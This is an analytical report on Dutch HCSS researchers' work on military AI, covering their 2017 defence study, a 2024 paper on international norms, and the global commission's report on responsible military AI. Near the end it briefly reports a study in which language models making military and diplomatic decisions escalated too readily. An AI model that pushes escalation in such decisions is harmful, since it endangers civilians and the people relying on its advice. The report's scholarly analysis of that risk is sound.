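# HCSS researchers on military AI: Tim Sweijs, Matthijs Maas and colleagues

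## The researchers and their case for AI in defence

The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) is a Dutch research institute for defence, security and geopolitics. It advises governments, non-governmental organisations and companies, and its staff have written about military AI since at least 2017. Much of this work has close ties to the Dutch state. The Ministry of Defence gave money to the research programme behind the institute's main study of the subject, and HCSS runs the secretariat of a global commission on military AI that the Dutch government set up. The main study includes a note that its views are the authors' own, but much of the advice suits a medium-sized NATO member deciding how to spend a limited defence budget.

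Tim Sweijs is the institute's director of research and the person mentioned most often below. According to his staff page, HCSS's *Tim Sweijs*, he leads more than 30 researchers and has given expert testimony to the UN Security Council and the European and Dutch parliaments. He trained in war studies, international relations and philosophy. Before HCSS, he worked at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, and on the research staff of NATO's Parliamentary Assembly, according to the Assembly's biography, *SWEIJS Tim*. The same biography lists him as leading a programme of long-range risk assessments for the Dutch defence and foreign ministries.

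Stephan De Spiegeleire is the first author of the 2017 study and had been writing since at least 2010 about what armed forces might look like after the industrial age. Matthijs Maas is the second author. His better-known writing on arms control and governance came later and was not HCSS work. Sofia Romansky wrote a 2024 paper with Sweijs on international norms. Paul Verhagen, who works on technology and geopolitics at HCSS and the University of Amsterdam, has lately spoken for the institute on AI and power.

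These researchers use "military AI" to mean any use of AI by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence analysis to targeting. This includes lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which can select and engage targets with little or no human intervention. Diplomats discuss them in the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS (the GGE), a UN body under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are separate and cover more than LAWS. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023.

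### The 2017 study

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* (2017), De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs ask what a country like the Netherlands should do about AI. They say they are neither AI specialists nor military professionals. They see not being military professionals as partly an advantage, because it leaves them freer to question what armed force is for.

After looking at a survey of more than 70 definitions of intelligence, the researchers settle on one from John McCarthy's group at Stanford, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Computation is internal, but an outsider can measure whether goals are achieved. The definition doesn't refer to brains or consciousness. For AI, they choose the textbook family of definitions that looks at behaviour instead of thought and judges it by the standard of rational rather than human performance. They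 do so because a machine gives its owner a military edge by surpassing people, even if only at something as narrow as reaction time.

This definition matters for the rest of the argument. If intelligence is any computation that helps an actor reach its goals, it can be used in procurement offices and early-warning networks as well as in missile guidance systems.

On the web page announcing their study, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense*, the HCSS researchers complain that most studies jump quickly from AI to autonomous systems, mostly weapons. In these studies, future forces resemble today's and do much the same things with AI-enhanced versions of the same equipment. De Spiegeleire and his co-authors call this way of thinking "industrial-kinetic", meaning that it equates force with steel, engines and firepower.

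The HCSS researchers use history to criticise how military planners think about AI. They argue that *Homo sapiens* outlasted the stronger and bigger-brained Neanderthals chiefly because it could cooperate flexibly with strangers. They also argue that the industrial revolution changed the world less through steam engines than through "social technologies" such as the division of labour, the modern firm and the government ministry. Their best example, in a footnote, is that cities in rich countries no longer burn down regularly. Better fire engines helped, but building codes and other prevention helped more, and the researchers think military planners still focus mostly on the equivalent of fire engines.

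The fire comparison is good, but the Neanderthal example is weaker. Cooperation among strangers also let people field mass armies, so the lesson that cooperation beats muscle doesn't help a minister decide which budget line to raise. The complaint about the literature still holds nine years later: Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, describes a focus on tactical applications, autonomous weapons and targeting as typical.

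### A wider set of options

In place of the usual focus, De Spiegeleire and colleagues draw a grid. Along one side run three levels of AI: narrow AI, which equals or beats people at specific tasks; general AI, which covers the full range of human performance; and superintelligence, which exceeds it across the board. Along the other side run four layers of "defence", like rings around a bull's-eye. Their suggestions for the first two levels of AI look like this:

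| Layer of defence | Who is in it | With narrow AI | With general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed force | Operators and their weapons | Watch the leaders and buy when a good chance comes up | Review whether the present force structure is robust |
| Ministry of Defence | The organisation that supports the operators | Look for short-term challenges and opportunities | Look for long-term ones |
| Whole of government | Every public body with a security task | Look for short-term challenges and opportunities | Look for long-term ones |
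| Defence and security ecosystem | Companies, researchers, citizens and others who could help | Explore new niches | Explore new niches |

They say most writing on military AI, and most of the spending, falls in the top-left cell. They cite a Pentagon budget request with 12 to 15 billion dollars for war games and demonstrations of new technology, including autonomous weapons and deep-learning machines. A small country can't match that, but it may not need to, because American systems, though expensive, could still be better value than anything it might develop alone. So a small force should let the leaders pay for the research and then buy selectively, as European defence industries have done with other large projects.

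Their case for looking further down the grid rests on how each layer works. Secrecy and a handful of suppliers make the top layer political and therefore dear. A ministry, by contrast, recruits staff and manages stock and budgets like any large organisation, so civilian software will spill over into it, with job losses that someone will have to manage. Across government, one department may write policy that contradicts another's without either of them knowing, and learning algorithms could bring such conflicts to light. (Whether politicians would then change their behaviour, the authors leave open.)

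They expect most from the outermost layer. Companies such as Airbnb and Uber create value through outsiders they neither employ nor choose, and a defence organisation might do something similar with people who have a stake in a country's security. It is less clear how much more security this would provide per euro. On this point the researchers write "we suspect" and "in our opinion" rather than giving figures.

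### Prevention and resilience

The researchers see great opportunities for AI in preventing conflict and in making societies better able to withstand it. Two of the study's 12 use cases cover these subjects directly.

The use case on conflict prevention takes its name, "P4", from medicine that is personalised, predictive, preventive and participative. In P4 medicine, sensors and data pick up early signs of illness, and the patient helps act on them before the illness sets in. Applied to conflict, the idea is to detect signs of trouble in data and intervene early by digital means, rather than late and heavily with an army. The researchers suggest that the same sensors, data and algorithms used in health might prove equally useful for defence and security.

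People who hand over data about their bodies for treatment have not agreed to its use by a defence ministry. The researchers know this, and call societal approval critically important. But they expect the debate on prevention and resilience to be more constructive than the one on "killer robots", which seems optimistic. Elsewhere in the study they ask whether the individual human being should become "the primary target of our purposive actions", with human flourishing as the goal. Even so, a government that predicts conflict from personal data and then acts on individuals would face objections about as fierce as those against autonomous weapons, and from many of the same people.

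The other use case, societal resilience, concerns what governments and the wider ecosystem can do for individuals. In the study's chapter on the ecosystem, a defence organisation would give app developers a reason to build tools for fragile or propaganda-ridden regions. Farmers, fishermen and mothers with smartphones in those regions would act as sensors, by noticing trouble, and as "effectors", by responding to it. Companies that profit from stability would contribute through their investments. The defence organisation would encourage all this without commanding it, and would keep its soldiers for cases where early action fails.

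The sketch is attractive, but it omits the risk to the participants. A local militia may take a fisherman for a spy if his phone sends data to a foreign defence ministry.

The rest of the list of use cases doesn't fit easily with the argument. The researchers label most of them by who acts on whom, and eight of the 12 carry the label for armed force against armed force, including algorithmic targeting, situational awareness and the handing over of missions. Some of the eight also carry other labels, and planning and medical evacuation are very different from killer robots. Even so, most of the researchers' concrete examples come from the layer they wanted readers to look beyond.

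### Advice, forecasts and superintelligence

The study's summary ends with seven recommendations for small and medium-sized forces. The forces should start from the security they want to achieve rather than from their existing structures. They should pick some quick wins, preferably in prevention and resilience, and make someone responsible for pushing them through. They should discuss opportunities, law, ethics and privacy with the wider ecosystem, keep up with a fast-moving field, and shift their plans and partnerships towards the lower rows of the grid. The shrewdest recommendation is to have someone make sure that new options are considered, because they have no advocates inside a ministry, while the big legacy programmes have powerful ones. The last recommendation is to start thinking about superintelligence.

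The timing of that last item came from surveys of AI researchers and theorists. Their combined median answers put the chance of a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person at 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. De Spiegeleire and his co-authors had limited trust in such dates, and cited a review in which expert forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. But they pointed out that the first two dates fell within the service life of equipment that armed forces were then buying. They also predicted that the boom of the 2010s would not end in another "AI winter", as earlier booms had, because funding was broader, research more open and the results already visible in daily life. No such machine existed by 2022, but they were right that a winter would not follow, and 2040 now looks late.

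The authors argued that superintelligence calls for extraordinary care, because humans displaced stronger species by being cleverer. They agreed with the analysts who expected major, "maybe even existential" threats. They asked who would speak for *Homo sapiens*, and whether governments could work together on controlling such a system while building up their own AI. They thought small and medium-sized powers might be well placed to start that effort, which might also open a new channel to China and Russia. They offered no design for it, but a Dutch defence minister could immediately contact the researchers already working on the problem.

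### Later calls to take part

Sweijs drew on the study at a European Parliament hearing in Brussels on AI and security, along with a second report about future capabilities for the Dutch army, according to HCSS. He made the most political case for adoption in an interview with the European Science-Media Hub, which HCSS quoted. He argued that the race for military AI is on and that Europe "can only have a say" in where it goes "if it participates". He also asked for rigour in the debate and a mixture of realism and idealism. The idealism is the belief that Europe, as a community of values, has something to contribute to how armies use AI, and the realism is the recognition that it must participate to have that influence.

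By the REAIM summit of 2023 he was describing AI's effect on war as incremental, a view he and his co-authors had found too timid in 2017. He told a session there that AI was changing war "not yet through Battalions of Anthropomorphic Terminators" but by entering existing applications throughout the OODA loop, the military's name for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. HCSS also quoted his example of how this could reach the strategic level, a deepfake of Vladimir Putin announcing a nuclear launch.

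Sweijs went further in the latest statement, made at a forum in Duhok, in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq. He attributed Ukraine's success to rapid innovation, with development cycles of weeks rather than the years Western militaries take. "The side that adapts fastest will succeed," he said, as reported by Willemsen (2026) in *Tim Sweijs*, an HCSS news item of 3 December. The panel advised Iraq to learn from Ukraine and equip its army against drones.

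This advice concerns the top-left cell of the 2017 grid. Sweijs does not retract the case for prevention and resilience in these statements, and a focus on drones is natural at a panel about them. But the war in Ukraine raises doubts about the older argument. In 2017, Sweijs and his colleagues wondered whether Russia's use of propaganda and influence signalled a cheaper and more effective approach to defence than the West's hardware. Russia later invaded Ukraine with tanks and artillery. The researchers also advised smaller countries to leave the development of AI weapons mostly to the great powers because of the cost. Yet Ukraine is not a great power, and by Sweijs's own account it out-innovates the West. If quick adaptation now matters more than a huge research budget, waiting to buy from the leaders looks like weaker advice than it did.

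Verhagen approaches AI adoption as a question of dependence. In November 2026 he discussed AI and war on the Dutch radio podcast *De Strateeg* with Roy Lindelauf, professor of data science and AI at the Netherlands Defence Academy. They talked about whether society and the armed forces have kept up with AI. De Cuijper (2026), in *De Strateeg*, summarises Verhagen as saying that the "digital Pangea", the borderless internet that people expected in the 1990s, is now breaking up into American, Chinese and European blocs.

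A follow-up episode a week later came closer to an answer, though a mixed one. Experts cited in *Hoe kwetsbaar zijn we door de ontwikkelingen van AI?* (de Cuijper, 2026) say Dutch forces are ahead in adopting AI and applying it in operations, but depend on American technology. Europe has the knowledge to play a larger part. The greatest challenge may lie outside military technology, in the digital infrastructure on which both the forces and society rely. This complicates Sweijs's argument about participation, because a country can adopt AI quickly and still have little say over it if someone else owns the underlying systems.

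### The arms-race objection

Critics of military AI can object that urging states to adopt it faster makes matters worse, because every state that speeds up gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Regulation is supposed to slow this process.

The 2017 study contains some evidence for the objection, because it describes two cases in which one side's adoption drives the other's. De Spiegeleire and colleagues write that the Russian defence establishment is uneasy about fully autonomous weapons, but that this could change if Russian forces faced growing numbers of them. They also write that Chinese military planners study American programmes closely and look for ways to match or leapfrog them.

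Sweijs's answer, as far as he has given one, is his remark that the race is already under way and that those who stay out of it have no influence over its course. The first claim is hard to dispute for a country the size of the Netherlands, since Dutch abstention would not slow the United States or China. It is weaker for Europe as a whole, which is large enough for others to react to. The claim about influence needs an account of how taking part leads to influence, which the remark doesn't include. Any state could use the same words to justify any programme. The Duhok maxim adds to the problem, because if the fastest side wins, every pause for testing or legal review appears to raise the risk of losing.

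The older study contains a better reply than the interview. A country that spends its AI money on early warning, or on making its bureaucracy less chaotic, gives its neighbours less to fear than one that spends it on autonomous weapons. That reply works only as long as the money goes there, and discussion has since moved towards drones and speed. The remaining hope is that states can race and agree on limits at the same time, which depends on whether there are limits they would accept. Sweijs and Romansky took up that problem in 2024.

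## How Sweijs and Romansky judge international norms

By 2024 governments and international bodies had written many principles on military AI, most in the previous five years. In *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, Sweijs and Romansky (2024) ask which of these principles could change what armed forces do. HCSS published the paper with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Sweijs was advising the secretariat of the Dutch-backed global commission at the time, so he had a stake in the field he was assessing.

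### How a norm takes hold

Sweijs and Romansky use "international norm" to mean a shared expectation of how states should behave. Such a norm isn't legally binding, but states may later write it into law. Bode (2025) uses the term more broadly, to include binding treaties, in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, a note published by HCSS.

States accept limits on weapons to prevent suffering, to protect an advantage, or to keep a new weapon from making everyone less safe. The paper's historical examples of attempted limits run from the crossbow in medieval Europe to land mines and cluster munitions. Some of these attempts failed; European armies, for example, went on using crossbows for centuries.

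The two researchers take their account of how norms spread from the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. "Norm entrepreneurs" propose a rule and a way of thinking about the problem. Once enough important states accept the rule, it becomes more attractive to the rest, and acceptance "cascades". Finally, states internalise the rule, and it shapes their interests and habits. Sweijs and Romansky add that the process is rarely this orderly.

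A government can also engage in "norm signalling", endorsing a rule for its reputation or to take part in the discussion while changing nothing at home. It can interpret the rule so broadly that it permits doubtful conduct, or break it and claim to be complying. Other governments can condemn this but often have few means of punishing it, so a long list of signatures is poor evidence that a norm works.

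### Three tests

Sweijs and Romansky name three conditions that help a norm to spread and last.

Adoptability is how likely key actors are to accept the norm, given their interests and values. With military AI, governments weigh the advantage they expect from a technology against their moral commitments. They also look at which other states have signed, and whether those states are allies or rivals. Powerful states have more chances to persuade others, and smaller ones may copy them.

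A norm is verifiable if someone can establish whether states comply with it, through formal inspections or looser means such as monitoring by non-state groups. It can fail this test because nobody can observe the conduct, or because the conduct is observable but no institution exists to monitor it. The second problem is easier to fix. For AI, inspectors could examine a system's technical characteristics or monitor its use in particular cases.

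Enforceability is whether anyone can make parties comply with a norm. Governments can restrict the software, hardware and skilled people that go into a system, or have engineers hard-code limits into it. After a breach, they can condemn the offender, prosecute individuals or demand reparations. Most of this depends on verification, since a state needs evidence before it can punish another. The paper also cites a review in which Maas and José Jaime Villalobos warn that states will find such intensive oversight hard to negotiate.

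### Six obstacles

AI is an all-purpose technology with no agreed definition. Sweijs and Romansky sensibly advise negotiators to stop looking for a perfect definition and choose one that suits the norm they are negotiating. In 2024, they described all modern AI as "narrow". General-purpose models have advanced a great deal since then, so that description is no longer a safe basis for a rule.

The inputs to military AI are hard to control. People can copy algorithms and share them online. Chips are physical, but they have civilian uses and a global supply chain, and older processors can run some trained models. For these reasons, some analysts reject the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as a model. Maas has written at length on this question.

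Private companies design most military AI systems, and armed forces buy and adapt them. The many actors involved each have their own interests, and when something goes wrong, it may be unclear who should be held responsible.

Rivalry between states makes them reluctant to give up a possible advantage. Sweijs and Romansky use this to help explain the deadlock in the GGE, which had agreed on little beyond 11 guiding principles in 2019. Rivalry also affects trade, because a government that fears AI-enabled weapons may stop selling components to a country that might build them.

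Sweijs and Romansky borrow the term "AI power paradox" for the problem that AI needs rules urgently but changes faster than governments can write careful ones. Rushing is also risky because early choices constrain later ones. Some actors may welcome a delay in making rules.

The remaining obstacle, verification, is the hardest to overcome. An AI upgrade needn't change a weapon's appearance. A system may also switch between modes with and without AI, so an inspector may see only the mode without it. Even a thorough inspection covers only the software installed that day, and the owner can update it after the inspector leaves.

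Outsiders can know that a system contains AI without knowing how much the AI decided. Sweijs and Romansky point to Israel's use of the tools known as "The Gospel", "Lavender" and "Where's Daddy?" in Gaza. Observers asked how much these tools influenced or even determined the choice of targets, and how the military had prepared their operators. Outsiders have also struggled to establish how autonomous some of the systems used by Azerbaijan, Russia and Ukraine are.

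The researchers don't think secrecy makes checking impossible. They cite a project in which Britain and Norway practised verifying the dismantling of a mock nuclear weapon. The comparison is limited because an army can restore deleted code in minutes but would struggle to reassemble a warhead overnight. The paper also mentions two more relevant techniques, software checks that protect private information and small external monitors. Monitors that kept running could in principle catch a later update, but states would have to let them run inside or alongside their weapons, and the paper doesn't explain why they would agree.

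### Thirteen initiatives compared

Sweijs and Romansky next compare 13 international documents. Seven concern military AI: the call to action from the 2023 REAIM summit, a US-led political declaration, a draft UN General Assembly resolution, two Latin American and Caribbean statements, a summary of NATO's AI strategy and the GGE's guiding principles. The other six cover AI more generally and include the EU's AI Act and recommendations by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. (The paper's text mentions seven general documents, but its table lists six.) They include civilian rules because most AI has both civilian and military uses.

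Sweijs and Romansky looked for the principles listed in each document, or for principles in the main text if there was no list. They grouped these into seven "focus areas" and checked the groups against the academic literature. They rated each document's attention to each area as low, medium or high, based on how much of the text it takes up and how detailed it is. International law takes up one of ten points in the US declaration, which counts as low, and four of the GGE's 11 principles, which counts as high. If many documents mention an area but say little about it, the researchers infer that states agree on its value but not on how to apply it.

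They call this method "admittedly rough", and it is. A flat prohibition takes one line, while an empty promise can fill a page.

The paper's annex then rates each area on the three tests:

| Focus area | What it asks for | Adoptability | Verifiability | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accordance with international law | Military AI follows existing humanitarian and human rights law | High | Low to medium | Low |
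| Responsibility and accountability | People stay answerable throughout a system's life | High | Medium | Medium |
| Explainability and traceability | People understand a system and can trace its outputs to its inputs | Medium | Low (potentially high) | Low (potentially high) |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Developers and users deal with harmful effects in advance | High | High (if prevention has failed) | High (in accordance with international law) |
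| Reliability | Systems perform consistently and predictably | High | Medium (at state level) | Medium (at state level) |
| Governability | People can detect unintended effects and switch systems off | Low | Medium | Low |
| Exchange of practices | Those involved share good practice | Low | Medium | Low |

International law scores well on adoptability partly because the commitment is vague. Most initiatives don't say which treaties or principles they mean, so each state can keep its own interpretation. This also leaves inspectors without criteria and courts without agreed red lines. Documents are similarly vague about responsibility, using phrases such as "meaningful human control" without saying what counts as enough control. Opinio Juris' *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain* (2023), for instance, makes the same complaint about "responsible AI" in the REAIM call to action.

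If only the person who deploys a system takes the blame, designers and commanders may feel less responsible for it. Sweijs and Romansky prefer to treat responsibility as a chain, in which anyone who contributed to the result might have to answer for it.

The paper relies on an earlier technical review that found a trade-off, "at least for now", between a model's performance and how well its predictions can be explained. An army might therefore choose a less transparent system because it works better, and military secrecy would then hide its workings further. Reliability raises a related problem, because individual drones in a swarm may move unpredictably even though the swarm as a whole does its job dependably.

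The high scores for bias and harm are the least convincing in the table. These norms apply once prevention has failed, so an inspector can verify only the damage. Yet Sweijs and Romansky criticise the initiatives for responding to harm instead of preventing it. An observer who finds dead civilians must also show that AI played a part in their deaths.

States already exchange practices, but within blocs. The researchers mention the AUKUS pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, and cooperation between China and Russia. Rivals have little reason to share details that could help an enemy fool their systems.

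All these ratings are two experts' judgements of documents and the literature about them. They don't measure how states behave, and the paper sets no threshold between a low and a medium score. The main text also differs from the annex in places. For example, the main text presents the verification of explainability as feasible, while the annex gives it a low score with high potential. The table is useful for finding a norm's weak point, but it is too imprecise to rank norms with similar scores.

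Bode's research suggests a bigger gap. She studies how armed forces in China, Japan, Russia and the United States design, test and use weapons with AI, according to the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*. She finds that these routines are already changing norms on the use of force while diplomats move slowly. If so, a principle could score high on adoptability while armies get used to doing the opposite. Sweijs and Romansky argue that norms develop through repeated dealings between states, so under their own theory, researchers need to study conduct as well as texts.

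### An example: switching off a drone

The tests could be applied, for example, to the rule that an operator must be able to switch off an autonomous drone. This rule falls under governability, though the example is not from the paper.

Adoptability is low. States disagree about which weapons such rules should cover, and the paper notes that China defines LAWS more narrowly than other supporters of a ban. A government with a narrow definition could sign the rule and then say that none of its drones fall under it. The rule would also have a military drawback. A drone that has lost its radio link can't receive an order to stop, and van Hooft, Boswinkel and Sweijs (2022) point out in *Shifting sands of strategic stability*, an HCSS study of arms control, that autonomy is especially useful where communications fail.

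Sweijs and Romansky rate verifiability higher, at medium. An inspector could ask for a demonstration, watch the drone shut down and examine the code behind the switch. But the demonstration wouldn't show whether the switch will still work after the next update, or whether operators have the time and authority to use it in battle.

Enforceability is low again. If the switch fails, the fault may lie with the manufacturer, the programmer, the commander or the state that lent the drone to an ally. An armed group that builds its own drone from open-source software has not signed any agreement.

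Governability's low scores in the official rating rest on unclear responsibility and competing legal frameworks, and have little to do with the difficulty of building an off switch. The annex also lists humans' "ultimate say over AI systems" as a strength of reliability, although it fits the paper's definition of governability better. A narrow rule about off switches might therefore score better than governability as a whole.

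### Whether existing law is enough

Some experts think new norms are unnecessary. Humanitarian law already limits how armies fight, whatever tools they use, and human rights law applies as well. On this view, talks about new norms divert attention and money from applying existing law.

Sweijs and Romansky agree that the law applies and say that new norms would build on it, but they argue that states still have to work out how it applies to AI. They also want rules to cover how the technology is made and spread, as well as how it is used on the battlefield.

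The point about application is strong. The law requires commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters, but it doesn't specify how certain an image classifier must be before a weapon fires. The point about reach is weaker, because existing law already extends some way beyond the battlefield. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (Boutin, 2023) discusses the responsibility of states that fail to ensure a system's compliance while they develop or acquire it. A legal analysis published by HCSS (2025) applies general principles such as sovereignty and due diligence to development as well as use. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a legal review of new weapons.

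The dispute is smaller than it looks, because a lawyer who wants detailed guidance for Article 36 reviews and a diplomat who wants a new norm on testing may ask for much the same document. That document would not solve the verification problem by itself.

### Controls from factory to battlefield

Sweijs and Romansky mainly recommend moving from concepts to technical and operational detail. In their view, states should first settle their values and red lines, then apply them to particular uses one by one. States should also specify which legal principles govern which uses, separate the duties of individuals from those of states, and work with industry to write standards for testing reliability. Sweijs and Romansky don't draft any of these rules. The global commission later issued its own recommendations.

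They also want the scattered initiatives to grow into an institutional regime, a lasting set of norms, rules and regulations. It would cover the whole chain of production, proliferation, deployment and employment. That chain comes from the 2022 study, in which van Hooft and colleagues looked at ten technologies that could upset strategic stability. By this they mean chiefly the confidence of nuclear powers that nobody gains by striking first. Older treaties often capped the number of weapons, which works badly when a crucial part is software. The 2022 study therefore asks how easily states can get through each stage, and where a control might stop them. AI and LAWS receive the same ratings:

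| Stage | What it involves | Ease for AI and LAWS | Example of a proposed control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Knowledge, skills and materials to build the technology | Low | Legal review of new weapons |
| Proliferation | Acquiring it from other states or groups | Medium | Strict export controls on chip-making equipment |
| Deployment | Platforms, infrastructure and technical skill to field it | Medium | Training for military personnel |
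| Employment | Organisation, doctrine and norms that affect its use | Low | Shared standards for human control |

Here "low" means difficult for the state that wants the weapon. Production scores low because advanced AI needs scarce talent, large amounts of data and costly chips, and because armies can't easily test it in realistic conditions. Few countries have the machines that make advanced chips, and the Netherlands is one of them. This gives the Dutch government a concrete means of influence. Sweijs didn't name one when he said Europe needs to participate in the AI race. But the influence comes from a civilian industry and doesn't depend on how fast the Dutch army adopts AI.

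The ratings cover only uses that could affect strategic stability, such as tracking nuclear submarines. Van Hooft and colleagues leave out simple autonomous weapons, though they quote an expert who says a determined group could already build one by mounting a machine gun on a tracked vehicle and adding a heat sensor and some code. Export controls on chip-making equipment would do little to prevent this. For cheap weapons of this kind, including many drones, regulators would have to rely mostly on rules about deployment and use, which are the hardest for inspectors to check.

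## The commission on responsible military AI and the rules HCSS staff propose

The Dutch foreign ministry launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) at the 2023 summit in The Hague. The ministry wanted the commission to help the different groups working on military AI understand each other better, and to give states, armed forces and companies practical advice. From July 2024, its members met in North America, East Asia, Southern Africa, the Middle East and Europe. The commission published its main report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025.

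### Who wrote the report

Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired the commission, and 17 other commissioners served on it. The commissioners held different views. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell had published arguments for banning autonomous weapons. The political scientist Michael Horowitz had written in favour of confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. Horowitz sat on the five-person drafting committee, while Russell and O'Connell helped run the working groups.

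A separate group of 31 experts, including Bode, Lindelauf and Maas, advised the commissioners. Members of this group also wrote 19 policy notes, with support from the British foreign ministry.

HCSS ran the secretariat under Michel Rademaker. Romansky was project coordinator and "penholder", the person who keeps the draft and works other people's changes into it, and Sweijs was scientific adviser. None of the three was a commissioner. A penholder can influence wording, but GC REAIM attributes the views in the report solely to the chair and commissioners, so they can't be assumed to be Romansky's or Sweijs's own.

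Outsiders commented on the draft in two rounds. They included the International Committee of the Red Cross and ministries from Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and Spain. The Dutch foreign and defence ministers then wrote a foreword. This involvement shows which governments were paying attention, but not that they controlled the text. The list of commenters includes no ministry from the United States, China or Russia, the states whose acceptance would matter most.

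### Which uses to regulate first

The commissioners divided military AI into 12 uses and rated each on four questions. Does it differ from civilian AI? Could a failure kill people or do other serious damage? How much does it depend on machine learning, which is harder to predict than software with fixed rules? And could a fault spread to other systems? These are eight of the 12:

| Use | Difference from civilian AI | Safety-critical | Dependence on machine learning | Risk of spreading faults |
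|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms and weapons | High | High | High | High |
| Command, control and communications | High | High | High | High |
| Cyber and information | High | High | High | High |
| Intelligence and surveillance | Moderate to high | High | High | High |
| Training | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Logistics | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Health and medicine | Low | High | Moderate | Low |
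| Human and legal resources | Low | Low | Low | Low |

GC REAIM gives the first four the highest priority. Regulators have good reason to start with weapons, although the HCSS researchers of 2017 wanted planners to look beyond them for useful applications. The ratings reflect the members' collective judgement rather than data on accidents. The members rated medicine low because it resembles civilian practice, which makes sense only if armies follow civilian medical rules.

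### A targeting aid from design to use

"Responsibility by design" means that developers and armed forces build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage and maintain it throughout the system's life. The principle also applies to the organisation using the system, so good software used by untrained officers would not satisfy it.

A targeting aid, for example, might sort drone footage and intercepted messages, then propose strikes to a commander. Singapore's armed forces are testing and gradually introducing a command system of this kind, which matches weapons to targets and suggests strike options. GC REAIM follows such systems through nine stages, adapted from a framework by the standards association of the IEEE, an engineers' organisation.

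The work starts before anyone writes code, when policymakers define the aid's purpose and limits and weigh the political, ethical, legal and technical trade-offs. They might decide, for instance, that it may propose strikes on radar stations but never on individuals. Limits are easy to set at this point, but once an army depends on the aid, officers will have reasons to resist them.

During development, the company's engineers collect training data, check its quality and build the system. Poor or unrepresentative data can make the system fail in places unlike those in its training data. The commissioners want designers to deal with bias at this stage too, because people are often unaware of their own biases. Government lawyers review whether the law would prohibit the system in some or all circumstances. International law imposes no direct liability on companies, so the commissioners urge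 developers to adopt responsibility by design and ask states to create incentives for it.

The defence ministry's buyers then check the aid and its data against what the armed forces need, and test it again. Testing continues in several rounds. The commissioners read states' duty of due diligence as already requiring them to test performance, reliability and legal compliance. The duty also changes as risks and best practice change, so a test that was good enough in 2025 may not be later.

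Before deployment, the armed forces train the people who will use the aid and the commanders and politicians above them. The commissioners describe four ways in which it could distort a decision:

- Automation bias: an officer accepts a proposed target despite evidence against it.
- Cognitive offloading: the officer leaves the thinking to the machine.
- Anchoring: an early estimate of civilian deaths influences later judgements, even after new information contradicts it.
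- Deskilling: after years of using the aid, commanders can no longer weigh civilian harm against military advantage without it.

Training may help with the first three. Deskilling is harder to address because it comes from using the system as intended. An army would have to make officers practise without the aid, which would take up some of the time the aid was meant to save.

During operations, senior commanders decide how units may use the aid. They watch for "data drift", in which conditions move away from those in the training data, and they update the system after further reviews. The units need to know how the aid fails. After an operation, the armed forces decide whether to keep, change or retire it.

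### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose the aid labels a civilian bus as a troop carrier and an officer approves the strike. As GC REAIM describes the law, the state is responsible for what its forces do, with or without AI. The officer can face criminal charges, but a prosecutor has to prove the officer's state of mind. Commanders are responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them, and the commissioners warn against extending that doctrine to machines.

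An officer who trusted a well-tested system in good faith may not have the state of mind that a war crime requires, and the manufacturer has no direct liability under international law, so only the state would be left to answer. The commissioners reply that responsibility is shared along the whole chain. But their second guiding principle requires engineers to design systems so that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators". Read literally, this puts the greatest burden on the operator, who has the least time and often knows the least about the software. Sweijs and Romansky had warned against this in 2024.

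The principle also assumes that operators can supervise the system well enough to deserve the blame, an assumption Maas has doubted. The commissioners themselves fear that people will become "rubber stampers".

### The main risks

GC REAIM is most concerned about how AI affects speed and uncertainty in a crisis. AI could warn leaders of an attack earlier and give them longer to think. It could also shorten the time for decisions and hide a rival's intentions, so that one side escalates by mistake. Not knowing how good the other side's AI is may add to the pressure.

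AI also spreads easily. States and armed groups already use it, together with commercial manufacturing, to make cheap attack drones. The commissioners worry that AI could lower the barriers to biological and chemical weapons. They see growing dependence on private firms that own the data, models and cloud services, and a widening gap between countries with and without these resources.

Civilians face perhaps the most acute risk in war. A system may mistake them for fighters or fail to recognise that someone is surrendering. Outside war, police and border forces may adopt military surveillance tools that mark people as suspects without enough evidence.

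The commissioners became more cautious about the benefits of military AI as they worked. They said in an earlier paper for the UN Secretary-General, GC REAIM's *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, that AI could improve targeting accuracy and potentially reduce collateral damage. In the final report they still list possible benefits, but find "little empirical evidence" that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm. They also cite repeated failures, such as misclassifying civilians.

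They are less careful when they state as established that autonomous weapons have a "war bias". The study they cite examined language models making military and diplomatic decisions. Such models may well escalate too readily, which matters for a decision aid but is little evidence about a missile that homes in on radar. The commissioners' own rule is that nobody should base claims about risk on speculation about what systems might do.

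AI could help inspectors monitor arms agreements continuously and assess stockpiles more accurately, which bears on the hardest problem in Sweijs and Romansky's work. It would help more with counting missiles than with finding out what software they run.

### Nuclear weapons

The members had not all agreed when they sent their paper to the UN. According to GC REAIM, "a number of Commissioners and Experts" called AI in the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons a red line, which implies that others did not go as far. The paper also mentions an Autonomous Incidents Agreement to reduce miscalculation among autonomous systems, but only as an idea that members had discussed, and it isn't among the final report's five core recommendations.

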